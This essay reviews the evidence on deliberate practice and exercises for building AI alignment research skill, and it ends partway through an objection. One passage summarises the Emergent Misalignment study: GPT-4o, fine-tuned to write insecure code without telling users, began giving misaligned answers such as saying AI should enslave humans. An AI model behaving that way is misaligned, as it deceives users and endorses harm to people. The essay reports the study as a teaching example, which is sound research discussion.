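# Whether deliberate practice can train research skill in AI alignment

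## What deliberate practice is and what the evidence for it covers

Deliberate practice is individual training in which a teacher identifies a learner's weaknesses and sets exercises that have corrected such weaknesses before, and the learner repeats them with prompt feedback. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson introduced the term with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer in a 1993 study of violin students. Psychologists have since studied it in chess, sport and several professions, and Alex Altair, an AI alignment researcher, has asked how to apply it in his field.

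Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some run experiments on models to find unwanted behaviour and test ways to remove it. Others, including Altair, work mostly with mathematics, looking for a theory of what an agent is and how it pursues goals. Altair wants to master this work and considers deliberate practice a powerful tool for mastering things, but sees two obstacles that a pianist or a chess player does not face. The first is that the feedback loops (the cycles of attempt, result and correction) are extremely long. A theorist who spends a few months on the wrong definition may not find out for years, whereas a chess player who blunders a queen finds out on the next move. The second is that the researcher almost never knows the correct action in advance, or even just after taking it.

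One way round this is to practise parts of research instead of the whole. Solving maths and physics problems, which come with answers, seemed to Altair to fit best. Altair thought this would certainly help, but perhaps not enough to justify the hours. Writing is another candidate, since it takes up much of Altair's time and a weekly post would bring quick reactions from readers. But Altair suspected that even weekly feedback is too slow and that it has to arrive almost in real time. Explaining ideas in tweets might be the smallest version of this exercise. Other people replied with exercises of their own. Whether any of these would count as deliberate practice depends on how strictly one defines the term, which psychologists have disputed for years.

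### Naive, purposeful and deliberate practice

Ericsson uses the term "naive practice" for repeating an activity and expecting repetition alone to bring improvement. A violin student does this when she plays a hard piece from beginning to end every evening and hopes it will get better. For someone in a profession, naive practice is doing the job. Naive practice sometimes brings no improvement. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine practising their instruments. The children did not recognise their mistakes, played the assigned piece through a few times, and essentially did not improve.

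Suppose the student instead practices only the four bars she keeps getting wrong. She slows them down, records herself, compares the recording with the sound she wants, and speeds up only when the notes are clean. This is purposeful practice. It becomes deliberate practice when a teacher listens to her, works out that the problem is how her left hand changes position, assigns an exercise that violin teachers have long used for that fault, and checks the result a week later. She still does most of the practice alone, between lessons.

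Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, drew five criteria from the 1993 paper:

- The task is well defined, with a clear goal that the learner fully understands.
- The learner can perform the task alone.
- Each attempt brings immediate, informative feedback that the learner can act on.
- The learner can repeat the same task, or similar ones.
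- A teacher designs the task for that individual and guides the practice.

Purposeful practice meets all of these except the one about the teacher.

Whole research projects tend to lack clear goals. "Work out how to keep a powerful AI system under control" is not a well-defined task, and much of a theorist's effort goes into finding out what the task is. Smaller pieces of research can have clear goals, such as proving a stated lemma or predicting an experiment's result before reading it. Theorists can usually work alone, and experimenters can at least run small tests without a team. Whole projects are harder to repeat, because each can take months and no two are much alike. Textbook problems and short pieces of writing allow far more attempts. Altair worried most about the feedback criterion, which alignment researchers have argued about at length.

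The remaining requirement is a teacher. For Ericsson, a teacher matters as someone who passes on what a field has learned about how to train people, and music teachers have had centuries to learn it. Experience alone isn't enough. He gives the example of a motivated student who takes lessons from an experienced Tarot reader and does all the assigned practice, but is still very unlikely to get better at predicting clients' futures. Alignment has experienced researchers who supervise newcomers, but the field is too young to have built up, as music has, a stock of exercises that turned earlier students into good practitioners. On the strict definition, then, an alignment researcher can do purposeful practice but not deliberate practice. Ericsson put Scrabble players who study alone in the same position, since no qualified teacher guides them.

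Other professions have the same difficulty. Ericsson and Harwell discuss an attempt to find deliberate practice among schoolteachers, in which teachers with more than ten years' experience kept diaries of activities such as preparing materials. Nobody objectively measured how well they taught, and no skilled teacher supervised their training, so the diaries could not show which activities made anyone better at teaching. A diary study of alignment researchers would have the same problem.

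### The violinists of West Berlin and Cleveland

The violin studies offer some evidence on how much a learner loses by having no teacher. The 1993 study took 30 students from the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated the ten "best" violinists as potential international soloists, and the researchers chose ten more from a larger set the professors named as "good". The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and would most likely become teachers. In interviews, the students estimated their weekly hours of practice alone for every year since taking up the violin. The more accomplished groups had accumulated more hours, and Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer concluded that practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts.

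Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the 1993 study with 39 students from the Cleveland Institute of Music and the neighbouring Case Western Reserve University. Recruiting them took four years. Unlike the original researchers, as far as the 1993 paper shows, they kept the interviewers from knowing which group a student was in and registered their hypotheses before looking at the data.

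| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | West Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The less accomplished violinists in Cleveland had again practised far less than the good ones. But the best averaged fewer hours than the good ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Differences between the groups accounted for 48% of the variation in hours in West Berlin and 26% in Cleveland, which is still a large effect. Both samples are small, as Macnamara and Maitra stress, and both studies rely on the violinists' memories. When students kept a diary for a week, it showed that they practised less than they had estimated. Even so, the 1993 paper said it was impossible for someone with less accumulated practice to catch up with the best if the best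 had started earlier and kept practising as much as they could. One of Cleveland's best violinists had practised for only 3,978 hours by age 18, fewer than the average in the least accomplished group.

The original researchers had counted all practice alone, without asking whether a teacher designed it. Macnamara and Maitra asked students for their hours of both practice alone and teacher-designed practice. Hours of teacher-designed practice distinguished the groups no better than hours of practice alone (23% of the variation against 26%), and the students rated practice alone as slightly more relevant to their improvement. These results give only limited encouragement to people who have to practise without a teacher, because conservatory students still draw on their lessons when they practise alone. Ericsson argued that years of lessons give musicians a mental picture of how a piece should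 sound, against which they can judge their own attempts. Newcomers to alignment don't have an equivalent picture to judge their research against.

The West Berlin study is also the source of the "10,000-hour rule". By age 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned that figure into a general threshold for expertise in his book *Outliers*. Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule, saying they found no evidence for a magic number. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

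### How much of the difference between people practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) widened the question from violinists to every field in which researchers had measured both practice and performance. It combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. A *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) raised the overall result from 12% to 14%, which is the figure recent papers give. The corrected figures below come from *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

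| Field | Variance explained, original | Variance explained, corrected | Participants (original release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 321 |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 11,135 |

Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and "variance explained" is the square of a correlation. In games, the original correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.51, so practice explained 26% of the variance. Predicting each player's rating from their hours of practice would make squared errors 26% smaller, on average, than guessing the average rating every time. The other 74% reflects everything else that affects the scores, including measurement error.

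The figure for professions is weaker evidence against Altair than it looks. It comes from only seven results, which covered computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, but no scientists. The recorded hours may also not all have been deliberate practice. Ericsson objected that one study had counted flying aeroplanes as practice, and Ericsson and Harwell point out that the researchers who studied referees said most of the recorded hours had little to do with making accurate calls. Much of the time counted was spent doing the job, or something close to it. Macnamara et al. acknowledged that deliberate practice may be less well defined in the professions.

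Practice could still work even if perfect measurements showed that it explained little of the variance in performance, because variance explained is about differences between people, while Altair wants to know what would change in one person. Hambrick and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical learners who all improve as they train. Those with the most hours can end up ahead of the rest, behind them, or level, depending on where each learner starts and how fast each one learns. Nobody in this dispute doubts that training can bring enormous gains. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a college student went from recalling 7 random digits to recalling 79 after more than 200 hours of training. An experiment comparing people who were trained with people who weren't would answer Altair's question most directly, but Macnamara et al. left such experiments out because they were asking a different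 question.

Their comparison of predictable and unpredictable activities is harder to dismiss. They rated each activity by how much the situation can change while a person is planning and acting, and by how many actions are possible. In the original release, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air. They did not rate research, but it probably belongs nearer the unpredictable end because the range of possible actions is vast, even though a research problem rarely changes during an attempt the way an emergency does. If so, hours of practice would poorly predict who does good research.

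Ericsson's main complaint was that the meta-analysis had not measured deliberate practice. Macnamara et al. had defined it as structured activity created specifically to improve performance, so they included lectures, private study and team training. For one group of athletes, they even included hours spent watching the sport on television. State-level athletes watched nearly twice as much of it as international athletes, who reported eight times as many hours of individual coaching. Adding these hours together hides the difference between individual coaching and other activities, which is central to Ericsson's theory.

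Ericsson and Harwell reanalyzed the same studies, keeping only results that met three conditions: an acceptable measure of expert performance, practice aimed at that performance, and practice done alone or under individual supervision. Fourteen results qualified, none of them from the professions. The average correlation rose to 0.54, which explains 29% of the variance. People misremember their practice hours and their performance varies from day to day, and this noise weakens the measured correlation. To correct for it, Ericsson and Harwell divided the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Assuming 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, they got 0.54 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.78, or 61% of the variance.

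Hambrick and colleagues were not persuaded. Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8, and using 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the 61% to about 46%. They also objected that Ericsson kept changing his definition of deliberate practice. He had sometimes written that performers could design it for themselves, and sometimes that a teacher must. (He replied that by "or" in "teachers or the performers themselves" he had meant "and/or".) After the 2014 meta-analysis, he had rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including some he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Seven of the eight results that he and Harwell later classed as deliberate practice came from studies he had rejected.

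The critics seem right that the standard has shifted, and Ericsson seems right that attending a lecture is not equivalent to corrected practice. The most useful result for alignment is a comparison that Ericsson and Harwell reported but did not emphasize. Practice with a teacher correlated with performance at 0.56 and practice without one at 0.51, a difference well within what chance could produce. With eight results in one group and six in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage for teachers. Still, the evidence gives alignment researchers little reason to give up on practice merely because nobody can teach it in Ericsson's sense.

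### How top scientists developed

Scientists do appear in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a 2025 review by Güllich, Barth and colleagues, who include Ericsson's critics Hambrick and Macnamara. The review combines 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers in sport, chess, music, science and other professions to examine what separates the very best from people just below them. In science, it compared Nobel laureates with nominees who never won, or with winners of high national honours.

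The laureates had made slower early progress. In physics and chemistry, 330 laureates had less citation impact in their early years than 1,595 nominees. In Germany, 45 laureates had taken longer to reach a first full professorship than 307 winners of the country's highest science award, and fewer of them had held scholarships as students. The laureates also had broader experience, both from studying or working in other sciences and from pursuits outside science such as music and crafts. Measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, the gap was 0.58 for breadth and 0.41 for slow early progress, both moderate effects.

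One proposed explanation is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. Another is that varied learning makes a person better at learning later on. Either would give a young researcher some reason to spend time outside alignment, but the pattern could also come from how the scientists were selected. A scientist can win a nomination or a national prize partly through early prominence and partly through later work. Among those who win one, the scientists with the slowest starts will tend to have the strongest later work, even if a slow start helps nobody. Such selection could produce a negative correlation between early and late performance. The paper rejects two other statistical explanations, restricted range and regression to the mean, because neither would produce that correlation.

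Güllich and colleagues also found that the world's best performers had practised their own discipline less than their near-rivals. That finding, which seems to contradict Ericsson, comes mainly from athletes. For scientists, the review reports ages at promotion, scholarships, citations and outside activities, but not hours of practice, and "practice" in another discipline can mean a degree, a job or a hobby. None of the datasets records whether any of the laureates drilled a part of research. Güllich and colleagues add that many world-class performers did practise their own discipline considerably, and that their amount of practice was much closer to their near-rivals' than to everyone else's.

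## Exercises that train separate parts of research

The people who answered Altair had no studies of researchers to draw on, so they described what they did themselves or had heard others recommend. Most of their exercises are purposeful practice. They differ in where the correction comes from, which can be an answer key, a published result, a more experienced colleague, or only the learner rechecking their own work.

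### Puzzles with known answers

Raemon, who works on the forum LessWrong, spent a week on *Thinking Physics*, a textbook that teaches through multiple-choice questions about what will happen next in a physical situation. The questions need little mathematics, but some people with a physics education still find them hard. They exercise the skill of working out what one is confused about, which Raemon calls "mapping out confusions" in *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*.

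Raemon sets out the routine in the post *Exercise*. The solver thinks alone for 20 minutes and with a partner for another 20, then writes down a probability for every answer before looking up the right one. Writing the probabilities down keeps the solver from later counting a vague hunch as a correct answer. The target is to be 95% confident and correct, as a rough sign that no major confusion remains. Afterward, the pair spend 20 minutes working out how they could have solved the problem better. This routine is for training. For the test, Raemon worked alone, allowed several days per question, and tried to get about five right without a miss.

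Raemon missed one of the five questions. The cause seemed clear, as Raemon was tired of the question and running out of time while one sub-problem was still confusing. Raemon felt significantly better at the puzzles by then, but reports no test from before the training, and five questions give little evidence of skill. Someone who answers 95% of such questions correctly will still miss at least one of five 23% of the time, and someone who answers only 60% correctly will get at least four right 34% of the time.

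An answer key is useful for correcting a false sense of progress. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, Raemon recalls trying several approaches to a first *Thinking Physics* problem, building models and making estimates. The work felt productive, but the answer was wrong. A study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right.

The answer key can't correct the choice of question, though, because the textbook's author has already chosen one that a beginner can answer. Much of a theorist's work is finding questions that are within reach. A solver can also get better at the exercises by learning the author's habits. Raemon allows this in the hardest version of the challenge, where the stated goal is to solve the book, not physics.

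### Predicting what a paper found

Garrett Baker relayed an exercise in which the reader takes a paper's abstract, tries to answer the paper's question without looking at the rest, then compares their attempt with the paper's and notes improvements or disagreements. The reader practices planning an investigation and gets feedback from the paper within hours.

Abstracts usually give away a paper's results before the reader can predict them. *A model of research skill*, an essay that draws on interviews with machine learning researchers, suggests reading papers in stages. The reader stops after the motivation and writes down an experiment that would test the idea, then reads only the method and writes down the results they expect.

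*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, can illustrate this, though many alignment researchers already know its result and would need a less famous paper for real practice. Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. The reader has to forecast how often it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Suppose a reader expects the training to affect only code and makes the forecast below. The actual figure, on a set of questions the researchers had selected, was about 20%.

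| Share of misaligned answers | Reader's probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 1% to 10% | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Over 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The squared errors add up to 1.26, where a perfect forecast would score 0. The reader would have done better by spreading the probability evenly over the three rows, as someone with no opinion would, for a score of 0.67.

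Before reading on, the reader designs an experiment to explain the result. One possibility is that the insecure code itself causes the misalignment. Another is that the deception in the examples causes it. Betley and colleagues separated these by changing the examples so that the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment did not appear. A reader who had thought only of varying the amount of code could list everything the training examples have in common, including what they imply about the assistant's intentions, before the next forecast about training. Because a single score is mostly luck, it would take scores on the next ten or twenty papers to show whether the habit helps.

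A reader who simply expected something dramatic would have scored well here too, but would have learned a bad lesson. Journals and researchers favour ideas that worked, as *A model of research skill* warns, so a reader who trains only on papers will come to expect too many successes. Forecasting one's own small experiments avoids this problem, but requires running them. A reader whose plan differs from the paper's approach may also have had the better plan.

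A graduate student in biomedical engineering offered Altair an exercise for reading papers. The student keeps a spreadsheet with a row for each major thing in an experiment, such as the virus that carries a gene or the injured mouse that receives it. The columns cover details, what the authors say is new, why it matters for curing disease, what the item is for, how it works, and what the paper found, preferably based on the student's own reading of the data. For Betley's paper, the insecure code and the security-class version would each get a row, and the column on disease would become one on controlling AI. An empty cell shows readers what they skipped, but someone else has to check the entries to catch a wrong one. The student says the exercise makes papers easier to read and the reading deeper, but describes no test of either effect.

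### Learning from other people's judgement

These exercises start from a question that somebody else thought worth asking. Research taste, the judgement of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, is harder to practise because a single test can take months. Taste also matters a great deal. *A model of research skill* gives the example of a four-step proof. A mathematician with an 80% chance of choosing the right move at each step succeeds in 41% of attempts, and one with a 60% chance succeeds in 13%.

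In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, proposed a way to get feedback on research ideas with less effort. The researcher lists ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any ratings they still disagree on after reflection. The researcher can also watch for other people trying the listed ideas and check the results against expectations. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, reading the history of science, and asking where one's own research community has been wrong recently. He calls the feedback noisy and lower in quality than what carrying out the idea would give, but hopes to get orders of magnitude more of it.

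*A model of research skill* puts the gain from a mentor at about 7,000-fold, since an hour's conversation can cover ten ideas while a large experiment may take a month. This figure counts every hour of the month, not only working hours, and treats a mentor's opinion as equal to an experimental result. Even so, a mentor can comment on far more ideas than a student can test. In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, usefully suggests that students predict the mentor's answer before hearing it. The student then gets a correction from every conversation, not only the surprising ones.

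The risk is that the student learns to predict the mentor instead of learning which research is good. Christian Szegedy, responding to Olah, said most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we hear from the people whose stubbornness paid off. Watching what happens when others try one's ideas is slower than asking a mentor, but it is the only exercise on Olah's list that can show the mentor is wrong. Olah also thinks nobody can develop taste in isolation, and recommends helping with someone else's project to see the work up close.

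*Film Study for Research*, by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, compares learning research to the way athletes study recordings of themselves and other players. Researchers rarely film each other, and a finished paper leaves out most of the thinking behind it, so Steinhardt recommends blogs where experts react spontaneously to new work, such as Andrew Gelman's on statistics. For decisions that play out over years, he reads detailed histories that include the dead ends, such as *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He combines this with a habit he calls "act-reflect-ask". For example, after seeing a proof, researchers ask themselves how they could have come up with it, and ask someone else if they can't find an answer.

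One commenter objected that blogs mostly show experts judging research, which is different from doing it. Steinhardt replied that judging earlier work is among the most important skills in research. The commenter agreed that it matters, but knew of many people who understand a literature well and can't produce anything interesting. The commenter seems right about what the blogs show. Another reader suggested videos in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers records himself solving problems, and these may suit someone like Altair better. Film study gives feedback only if the viewer makes some kind of prediction, and a viewer of these videos could do that by pausing, choosing the next step, and then seeing what Gowers does.

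### Reviewing a problem already solved

Raemon's *The "Think It Faster" Exercise* trains metacognition, the habit of noticing and steering one's own thinking. It needs no mentor or answer key. It grew out of a question Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, asks himself after a long chain of thought: "How could I have thought that faster?"

The person first lists the steps they actually took to solve the problem, then lists the fewest steps an impossibly clever solver could have taken. They add steps to the short list until it no longer looks like magic, and remove wasted steps from the long one. The remaining difference between the lists points to a skill or principle that would have helped. Finally, the person names a task in the coming week where it might apply and plans how to remember it.

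Raemon's own example is designing a page for editing a glossary. Raemon had worked on it for three days when a colleague, Oliver Habryka, looked at it and produced a much better design in 20 minutes. Raemon concluded that one should identify all the constraints at the start and look for a design that meets them together, instead of trading one off against another. Raemon also thought that starting with the simplest design would have been quickest.

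In that case a colleague's better answer showed Raemon that time had been wasted. Often there is no such answer, and the exercise gives no way to check whether the solution was right. The person may also invent a shortcut that looks obvious only in hindsight. One of Raemon's readers pointed out that when a task takes longer than it feels it should, the person's sense of how long it should take may be wrong. Lessons are also easy to forget. Raemon once spent days on elaborate instructions for a language model, found that the simplest version worked better, wrote this down, and made the same kind of mistake the next day.

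After two years of practice, Raemon gets most of the benefit from a five-minute version of the exercise, done about three times a week. Raemon thinks the exercise helps most when it leads to a specific new habit. Workshop participants produced interesting results during the workshop, but Raemon suspects that few kept them up.

### Lynette Bye's post a day

Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, wanted to write faster and had read Ericsson. An experienced blogger advised her to publish a post every day for a month, but she settled for drafting one every day for a week. She missed the fifth day because of a migraine, and by the end of the week she had started four posts but had none ready to publish. One lacked an example, and another never got past an outline because the subject kept growing (it eventually became nine thousand words across three posts). She spent two months revising the drafts,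 then tried the same thing twice more, with much the same result.

Bye decided that she had been putting in more effort when she needed to change her approach. She had spent most of her time writing in the way she already knew, which is close to naive practice. But the failed weeks were useful as a record of what slowed her down. Her posts got longer as she added material, and she kept stopping to do research or find examples. Editing took at least as long as the first draft and often meant restructuring the whole piece.

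She chose to practise outlining, which might help with both the length and the editing. Each day she outlined a post and then drafted it from the outline, so she knew by evening whether the outline had worked and could change her method the next morning. She rated the first day about 25% successful. The idea was too vague, she was tired, and she had ChatGPT write a crude draft. She concluded that she should pick topics whose whole outline she could already picture. On the second day she finished a short post by following the outline and avoiding tempting digressions. The third day was 75% successful. On the fourth she produced a short draft but didn't like its structure, and on the fifth she had another migraine.

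None of the drafts ballooned, and revising them took two weeks instead of two months. But Bye was one person grading her own work over four working days. She had also begun to choose easier topics, and short posts on easy topics take less time to revise regardless of how well they are outlined. Three of the four drafts still needed revision, so the editing problem remained. One commenter thought she had picked the wrong bottleneck and should practise publishing things she wasn't fully happy with, and Bye agreed that this was part of her goal. Her experiment supports her diagnosis more than her solution, because repeating the whole task three times had not worked, and when she split it up she at least knew what to change each day.

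### Choosing what to practise

A coach would have supplied both the diagnosis and a technique that works. In *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off*, Bye argues that practice is much harder for people who have to invent the technique. The student in Ericsson's memory experiment was stuck at 18 digits until he devised a way of grouping his groups of digits. Bye advises people without a teacher to ask more experienced colleagues how they developed a skill, and to start from their answers.

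Textbook problems come with ready-made techniques, but they may have little to do with what holds a researcher back. Altair doubted they were worth the hours, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called them the wrong move because they don't clearly lead to the goal. The commenter advised picturing the desired end state in detail and working backwards to something one could plausibly do now.

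Working backwards from a goal works when someone can describe the end state. A researcher who wants to build a known kind of experiment can list what it requires and practise the missing part. Altair is looking for a theory of agents, and nobody can yet say in detail what the finished theory would look like. Working backwards from a vague goal can lead to what Bye calls "fabricated goals", concrete targets that a person can meet without getting closer to the real aim. She suggests trying a small, time-limited goal and checking often whether it is helping.

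The better reply to the objection is to start from the work itself and look for what keeps going wrong. Few alignment researchers seem to do this. Over three or four years, one person informally asked between 12 and 20 of them how they improve at research. More than half had no answer, argued that such messy work can't be improved directly, or said the best way is to do the work and watch for improvements. The questioner suggested that the last group test their view by working as usual for a week while noting every idea for improvement, then spending 20 minutes only looking for such ideas, and comparing the two lists.

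A theorist who does this might find that drafts stall for lack of an outline, in which case Bye's exercise fits. A theorist who finds they spent months on a problem without noticing a basic confusion would have a clearer purpose for *Thinking Physics* than Altair gave it. Practising even a well-chosen sub-skill may not improve overall performance. *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club* describes a month of drills for Downwell, a fast video game. Raemon studied slow-motion recordings, noted the cause of every injury, and practised counting bullets. Many of these small skills improved, but Raemon did not get reliably better at the game.

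## Whether research gives the feedback that practice needs

A Downwell player at least finds out within minutes whether a run went better than the last one. A researcher may wait months or years, which is the difficulty Altair started from in *Deliberate practice for research*. A sceptic can turn it into an argument that practice won't work for research at all:

1. Practice improves a skill only where errors show soon and clearly.
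2. The outcomes of research come late and are hard to read.
3. So nobody can train research skill through practice.

The conclusion follows from the two assumptions, but "soon and clearly" covers several different properties of feedback, and "research" covers dozens of different skills.

### Speed, noise and richness

A commenter on *Feedbackloop-First Rationality* describes feedback by its speed, noise and richness. Archery gives fast feedback, because the archer sees within a second or two where the arrow lands. High-frequency trading also gives fast feedback, but it is so noisy that the hard part is finding the signal. Richness is how much information each result contains. People who message strangers on a dating site learn only whether they got a reply and what it said, while people flirting face to face get a constant stream of expressions and tones of voice.

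Whole research projects are slow. Olah reckons that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their choice of problems. Some arithmetic with invented success rates shows what this costs. A researcher who finishes a project every six months sees 20 outcomes in ten years. Suppose training raises the share of projects that succeed from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher would need this many projects before the training, and as many again after it:

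n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives roughly 390. At two projects a year, the whole comparison would take nearly 400 years. Someone who makes two small, checkable predictions every working day makes about 500 a year and could detect the same improvement in those predictions in about 19 months.

Project outcomes are also noisy. A good idea can take many tries before it works, as the machine learning researcher leogao notes in *leogao's Shortform*, and a long project will almost certainly contain a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good idea fails in half of all attempts and a bad one in 90% of them. A researcher who starts at even odds should still give the idea a 36% chance of being good after one failure, and 15% after three, provided the failures had unrelated causes.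 Three attempts are practical if each takes a day, but few people will make a third if each takes three months.

Still, the figure of 390 projects is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to prove, by counting successes, that research training works. A chess player would also need hundreds of games to show, from results alone, that training had raised their score from 50% to 60%. Chess players learn anyway, because they go back over a lost game and look for the move that lost it. A researcher can review a failed project in the same way and learn more than the fact that it failed. The commenter suggests a similar remedy for forecasting, where each question may take months to resolve and yields only a few bits of information. Forecasters who write out their reasoning can correct the whole chain of thought when the answer arrives.

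Going back over a project doesn't always show what went wrong, though. Another of Raemon's readers gives the example of chemistry before Robert Boyle, when experimenters lacked the theory they needed to get fine-grained feedback. An alchemist who failed to make gold had plenty of evidence in the crucible but couldn't interpret it. Alignment theorists may also be unable to interpret some of their failures.

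Whole research projects clearly don't provide the immediate, informative feedback that Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice requires. People can still learn from worse feedback, but more slowly.

### Which research skills get quick corrections

Neel Nanda wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) after supervising more than 20 papers, mostly for people who study the inner workings of AI models. He sorts the skills of this work by how long a learner waits to find out whether they got something right:

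| Wait for feedback | Examples of skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; rejecting a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

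Nanda advises beginners to learn the quick skills first. He suggests spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each to work out what went wrong, and then moving on to sprints of a week or two. Until beginners can choose good problems, he says they should "cheat" by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for a problem. At three working days each, 20 small projects would take about three months, compared with ten years for 20 six-month projects, though the small ones exercise fewer skills.

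Some mistakes in the quick group stay hidden for longer. Nanda mentions subtle bugs, and experiments that appear to support a conclusion but don't. A beginner who formats a model's input wrongly can run 20 experiments in a day and get misleading results from all of them.

Nanda's order suits people who experiment on models. A theorist like Altair can often find out within a day whether a lemma holds, but not whether its definitions are useful.

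Experimenters also face a version of this problem. They can learn in an afternoon that a training method removed an unwanted behaviour from today's model, but still have no feedback on whether it would work on a far more capable one. Researchers disagree about how much the quick results matter for those more capable models. The commenter doesn't list relevance, the property Raemon worries about most. In Raemon's experience, feedback on thinking skills is either quick and reliable but only loosely related to what people care about, or very slow and hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

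Nanda's main shortcut for the slowest skills is a mentor. He has learners predict the mentor's answers, and also has them restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they missed, which gives them more detailed feedback than a rating alone.

Asking mentors to judge ideas works best when they have watched many ideas succeed and fail. In alignment, Raemon observes, the most respected researchers still disagree about which parts are hard and what counts as progress. If a mentor is wrong about that, asking more often won't help, because the mentor will repeat the same error. A student could take one idea to two mentors who disagree and ask each to explain the other's mistake. That would at least expose the error, but the student would still have to decide who was right.

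### Raemon's nested loops

Raemon's response to bad feedback is to treat the design of better feedback as the main job. The idea dates from 2021, as Raemon recounts in *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*. Oliver Habryka thought alignment researchers should show that they could think well in a field such as physics or materials science, where other people could tell whether they knew what they were talking about. Many replied that they couldn't spare months or years for this. Raemon looked for a faster version, and in 2023 proposed a kind of training with five elements:

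- Do difficult exercises in a variety of fields, where it is obvious how well one did.
- After each exercise, work out how one could have thought better.
- Find or design exercises closer to one's real goals.
- Improve the feedback in one's actual work, starting where poor reasoning holds it back.
- Try some things that seem helpful even if one can't explain why.

The exercises have three nested feedback loops. In the innermost, solvers answer one *Thinking Physics* puzzle, reflect on it and pick the next. They grade themselves partly on the answer but mostly on whether they learned something new about how to think. In the middle loop, they check whether they are getting better at these puzzles in general. In the outermost, they check whether they are getting better at their day job and consider which other exercises might help more.

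Each loop tests whether the one inside it is working. If someone's puzzle scores rise for months but their day job goes no better, they should change the exercises. Raemon quotes Romeo Stevens as saying that people who practise hard without improving are "pulling on fake levers", meaning that they have misunderstood what the skill consists of.

The outermost loop is as slow and noisy as the sceptic says. One commenter asked how anyone would know that the training worked, since people need it because their own field gives poor feedback. Raemon's partial answer is to narrow the gap between puzzles and participants' jobs from both ends. In Raemon's view, two earlier organisations that taught thinking skills, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage Research, had started from large, vague ambitions and taken a step or two towards something concrete. Raemon instead started with puzzles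 and planned to work up to research projects of about a week. Talking to workshop participants, who could spare days but not months, persuaded Raemon to work backwards from their jobs as well. After the puzzles, participants would name a skill they lacked at work and design an exercise for it, or at least find a regular time in the job to reflect.

Predictions about one's own plans fall between the two ends. Raemon's sequence of posts, also called *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, recommends making predictions whose outcomes would change what a person does next. A theorist who starts a proof on Monday might write down a 70% chance that the approach still looks promising on Friday, and a 40% chance that a colleague finds a gap in it. The theorist can check both predictions within the week, even if nobody learns for years whether the theorem mattered.

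Raemon applies the same idea to feelings, such as a creeping sense of being down a rabbit hole. People who rely on these feelings can fool themselves, so after each puzzle they check which ones were right. If a researcher learns that their sense of being stuck is right 80% of the time, they can use it as an early warning in a project whose result is years away. This seems to me the best part of the framework, but it has an obvious weakness: the 80% was measured on puzzles and may not hold for research.

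Raemon had tried the training for only a couple of weeks before publishing it, and thought it too early to say whether it worked.

### The objection from early science

One commenter replied that habitually putting feedback first could do real harm in alignment. A feedback loop, in the original sense, needs a goal, a way to check how far away it is, and a way to get closer. An engineer with a product in mind has all three, but a scientist at the start of a new field doesn't know what the goal is, and much of the work is thinking of new possibilities before anyone can choose among them.

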